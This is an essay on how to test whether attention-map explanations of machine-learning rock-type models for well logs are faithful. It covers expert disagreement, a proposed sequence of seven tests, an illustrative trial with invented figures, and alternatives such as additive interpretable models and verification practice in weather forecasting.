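The task was hard because participants had one image and almost no background, and Bond and colleagues accept that several interpretations were geologically sound. Their strict scoring left 32% of answers unclassified. Participants recognised inversion in 31% of the rest.

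Better data seems to reduce the disagreement. In *Structural model creation*, Bond, Johnson and Ellis (2015) gave 19 geoscientists data on the same geology from 11 boreholes, with the rock units and faults already marked, and 69% recognised inversion. This group was small and came mainly from mining, so the comparison with the first group is only rough.

Experts disagree about categories as well as structures. *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* (2026) offers no common baseline for classifying seismic facies (bodies of rock that look similar in seismic images) because the boundaries between classes depend too much on the interpreter's expertise and aims.

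An error could go unnoticed even if every expert finds the map plausible. Suppose one geologist labelled the wells used to train a model and mistook feldspar-rich sands for shale. The model would repeat the mistake, and its map might link each sand to real shale beds. The geologist would find both the label and the map convincing. Higgs and colleagues write that an explanation that fits a scientist's prior understanding may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

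A study of landslide monitoring shows how an expert review can favour the model. In *A human-on-the-loop approach for labelling seismic recordings from landslide site*, Jiang, Murray and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort recordings from the French Alps into earthquakes, smaller quakes, rockfalls and noise. When the network's prediction differed from an expert's label, they asked the same expert to look again, this time with a map of the parts of the signal that had influenced the network. The expert changed nine labels, all to the class the network had predicted. The network's detection rate for quakes rose from 56.5% to 68.4% because the number of recordings labelled as quakes fell from 46 to 38, while the number it detected stayed at 26.

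The nine corrections may well be right. In two of the three published examples, the recording has no clear sign of the event the expert first reported. But the expert reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistakes the expert and the network shared stayed in the data. Jiang and colleagues also had no comparison group that reviewed the recordings without the maps, so it is impossible to tell whether the maps helped the expert, misled the expert or made no difference.

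### A proposed sequence of tests

Geologists therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on whether they find a map convincing. The seven tests below are a proposal that combines ideas from the studies discussed so far, not an established standard. The first five need only a computer, while the last two need rock samples and people.

| Test | What a good result would show | What it would leave open |
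|---|---|---|
| Noise at the logging tool's known error | Chance errors in measurement don't decide what the map highlights | Whether the model used what the map highlights |
| Repeated training runs | The pattern doesn't depend on one run or one choice of wells | Whether every run learned the same shortcut |
| Removal of attended depths | The prediction depends on the highlighted beds | Whether it depends on them for a sound geological reason |
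| Synthetic wells with planted evidence | The map can point to evidence that a model must have used | Whether it does so in real wells |
| Moved bed boundaries | The map follows the rock, not a fixed position | Which part of the model makes it do so |
| Comparison with cores | The label is right, and the highlighted bed is what it seems to be | Why the model chose the label |
| Blinded trial with geologists | The map helps people catch wrong predictions | Whether the map is faithful |

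The noise should include both random counting errors and calibration errors, which shift a whole curve. The tester should also record the model's label for each noisy copy of the log. Suppose that in 100 copies, the label changes in 5 and the brightest bed on the attention map changes in 40. The brightest bed then changes in at least 35 copies where the label stays the same, so the map fails this test.

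Retraining the model from different random starts shows whether an attention map reflects the task or just one training run. Suppose 20 equally accurate runs all label an interval as sandstone, but 11 of the maps highlight a bed above it and 9 highlight a bed below. Each map could be faithful to its own model, but a geologist shouldn't cite either bed as geological support for the label, because which bed is highlighted depends on the random start.

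The choice of training boreholes matters too. Aiken, Gilpin and Becker (2026), in *Expert lithological labels do not improve learning*, trained a network to summarise measurements of seabed cores from 296 boreholes. They retrained it 30 times, each time holding out 10% of the boreholes. They never divided a borehole between training and test data, because neighbouring readings are so similar that a random split would put near-copies in both. Before they removed 133 physically impossible density readings (0.056% of the density data), two of the 30 runs had R² scores of −82 and about −600,000, while the median was 0.997. A team that ran only one split would probably have missed the problem or concluded that the model had failed.

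In the removal test, the tester replaces the readings in a highlighted bed with other realistic readings, as in the deletion tests described earlier, then does the same for a bed the map does not highlight. The two beds should be equally thick and equally far from the labelled depth, since nearby beds may matter more regardless of the map. If replacing the highlighted beds changes 30 of 100 labels and replacing the others changes 28, the map is hardly more informative than distance from the labelled depth.

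Synthetic wells can provide a known answer, as the generated seismic section did for Bond and colleagues. *GeoDecider* (2026) notes that different rocks can have overlapping log responses, and a tester can build this overlap into a synthetic well. Suppose two equally common rocks have identical readings, and only the bed five metres above shows which one is present. A model that uses only the labelled depth would be right half the time. A model with 98% accuracy must have used the bed above, so a faithful explanation has to identify that bed. An attention map could still miss it, because after the first layer other depths may carry that bed's information.

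The tester can also check boundaries in the same wells by moving the contact between a sandstone and a shale down in half-foot steps and checking that the edge of the bright area moves with it. GIAT would probably pass because its bias matrix follows the logs, which is another reason to map the matrix and the learned scores separately. The sequence of labels also needs checking at boundaries, because a model that skips a one-foot shale will produce a smoother sequence than one that finds it. *GeoDecider* treats continuity between neighbouring depths as a useful sign of a good interpretation, but only as a proxy for geological validity.

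Cores are the best evidence about the rock, but labels based on them can be an unfair standard for a model. In *Facies classification from well logs using an inception convolutional network* (2017), geologists assigned the labels using cores and their knowledge of the area, while the network had only the logs. Petrologists distinguish two of the rock types by grain size, which the logs may not capture. The network may therefore mislabel a rock because it lacks information, and no explanation of its output can supply that information.

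Labels can also depend too closely on the model's own inputs. Aiken and colleagues found that their network separated rock types about equally well without geologists' labels (0.958 out of 1) and with them (0.959). The labels added almost nothing because geologists had assigned them largely from the same properties that the instruments measured, such as colour and density. Agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the rock beyond those measurements. Aiken and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model works for the right reason.

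Laboratory measurements that the model never saw, such as porosity, would be more independent but are harder to predict. On new boreholes, the network's summaries predicted such properties with a median R² of only 0.20, compared with −0.02 for depth alone. Whatever the team measures, it should choose the core intervals before seeing the maps and include some where the model and the geologist agree. Otherwise it would repeat the gap in Jiang and colleagues' review.

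### A trial with invented numbers

The last test measures whether geologists catch more wrong predictions with the map than without it, which is what matters most to the engineer. Bhusal and colleagues' experiment with students showed that trust ratings can't measure this.

The team would take predictions from cored wells, where it knows which labels are wrong, and ask geologists to flag the predictions they would recheck. The geologists would see the logs and the label for each case. The team would randomly assign each case no map, the real map, or a map from another prediction. The geologists wouldn't know which labels were wrong or which maps were real. If the maps from other predictions helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from looking harder at each case, not from the map's content.

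The figures below are invented. Each group of cases has 200 predictions, of which 40 are wrong, and the table gives two possible results for the real map.

| Cases | Wrong predictions caught | Correct predictions flagged (false alarms) | Discrimination, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 1.28 |
| Real map, result A | 28 of 40 (70%) | 40 of 160 (25%) | 1.20 |
| Real map, result B | 28 of 40 (70%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 1.81 |

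In both results, geologists catch eight more errors with the map, but in result A they also raise 24 more false alarms, so the map may only have made them more suspicious. To account for this, the last column converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the position for false alarms from the position for errors caught. With no map, that is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. In result A it is 0.524 − (−0.674), or about 1.20, so geologists were no better at telling wrong predictions from correct ones. They improved only in result B. In result A, asking them to flag more cases might have worked as well as the map.

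False alarms also cost money. Suppose every flag leads to one check, such as a second look at the rock fragments. In result A, the map leads to 68 checks instead of 36 and catches 8 more errors. The 32 extra checks are worth their cost only if missing an error costs more than four checks. An error that put cement in the wrong place would easily cost that much.

The balance changes when the model is more accurate. GIAT was right about 95% of the time in its blind wells, which would mean 40 errors in 800 predictions. If geologists caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in result A, the map would lead to 122 more checks for the same 8 errors, or about 15 checks per error. A trial should therefore include wrong predictions in roughly the proportion geologists will meet at work, or adjust its results to that proportion.

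Forty errors are also too few for a firm answer. If each group had 40 separate errors, the difference between 50% and 70% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even this 20-point gain would be less than two standard errors.

A map could also pass the trial without being faithful. If it happened to be bright wherever the hole was damaged, it would remind geologists to distrust the logs there, even if the model had ignored the damage.

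### Relying on simpler models

All this testing is expensive, and some researchers would avoid much of it by building a model that needs no separate explanation. Youssef, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Landslide susceptibility modeling by interpretable neural network*, did this for the eastern Himalaya, where they had mapped 2,289 landslides. Their model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

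S = S₁(χ₁) + S₂(χ₂) + S₃(χ₃) + …

S is one location's susceptibility to landslides. Each χ is either a single input, such as slope, or a product of inputs, such as slope times rainfall. Each term is a curve that a geologist can plot and inspect. With products of up to two inputs, the model was over 98% as accurate as a conventional deep network, and with products of up to three it was over 99% as accurate.

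When a model's output is a sum of terms, those terms are a faithful explanation by construction. If slope times rainfall contributes 0.4 and two other terms contribute 0.2 and −0.1, the output is 0.5, and nobody needs a deletion test to find out what each term added. A rock-type model of this kind could show an engineer that the gamma-ray curve had pushed a feldspar-rich sandstone towards "shale" and that the photoelectric curve had not. An attention map over depths can't separate the effects of the two curves.

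Simple models have problems too, though. Youssef and colleagues trained theirs partly to imitate a deep network, so it could have copied some of that network's mistakes. When two inputs rise and fall together, several ways of dividing the credit between them can fit the data equally well. Their inputs also describe one place at a time, while geologists reading a log also use the trends and boundaries around each depth. A developer could add averages of the readings above and below as extra inputs, but whether such a model would match a transformer is an open question.

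Physics offers another alternative. *A leap of faith*, from the European Geosciences Union, describes work by Degen and colleagues (2025) on stresses in underground rock. Their model is a fast substitute for a slow physical simulation. It learns from a limited number of simulations, and researchers can then run tens of thousands of cases with different rock properties to see which properties matter. For Nördlich Lägern, a potential Swiss site for nuclear waste, the properties of the stiffer rocks affected the stresses more than those of the clay that would hold the waste. Engineers can act on that by measuring the stiff layers more carefully.

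When the researchers varied the thickness of the layers, even this model predicted stresses poorly where the layers met, until they gave each layer a fixed number of data points.

Degen and colleagues could rely on known equations for the forces in rock. No equation turns well logs into a rock type, but a geologist could calculate the logs a predicted rock should produce, as in the sandstone example in the first section, and compare them with the measurements. This could expose a label that doesn't fit the data, though it wouldn't explain why the model chose it.

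### Relying on tested performance

Others would judge a model by its results, whatever happens inside it. Weather forecasting is the best argument for this, because ECMWF and other centres can check their forecasts every day. A model can improve its average score by making its forecasts too smooth, so ECMWF also measures how much the forecast weather varies. Its specialists test whether a model still works when some observations are missing, and they examine individual storms. Two early AI models predicted the location of Cyclone Freddy well but not its peak pressure, a weakness that an average score could easily hide.

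*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) also cautions that strong overall scores are not enough for trust. It reports that ECMWF's revised AI model predicted record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the conventional model did, although the historical data contained no clear parallel. ECMWF chose this example, and one storm proves little, but it shows that such a model can predict an event unlike those in its training data.

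Li, Yang and Li could apply several of these checks to GIAT. They could remove one log at a time to simulate a failed tool, and report accuracy separately for thin beds and rare rocks. They could also compare the number of beds GIAT predicts per hundred metres with the number in cores. If GIAT predicted 20 beds where the cores contained 35, it would be smoothing the geology, as some weather models smooth the weather.

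*Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) argues that robust verification of a complex automated system is nearly impossible because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. It also cites evidence that forecasters working with automated guidance have outperformed the guidance alone, and calls for explanations that forecasters can understand.

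The problem is worse in wells because cores are scarce. A model that mislabels one bed in ten would have about a 4% chance of labeling 30 independent test beds correctly. More test beds wouldn't help if the same shortcut worked on all of them. If the shortcut were something like the caved-in shale, a geologist could use a map that had passed the removal test to spot it before the model was used on a well where the hole was intact.
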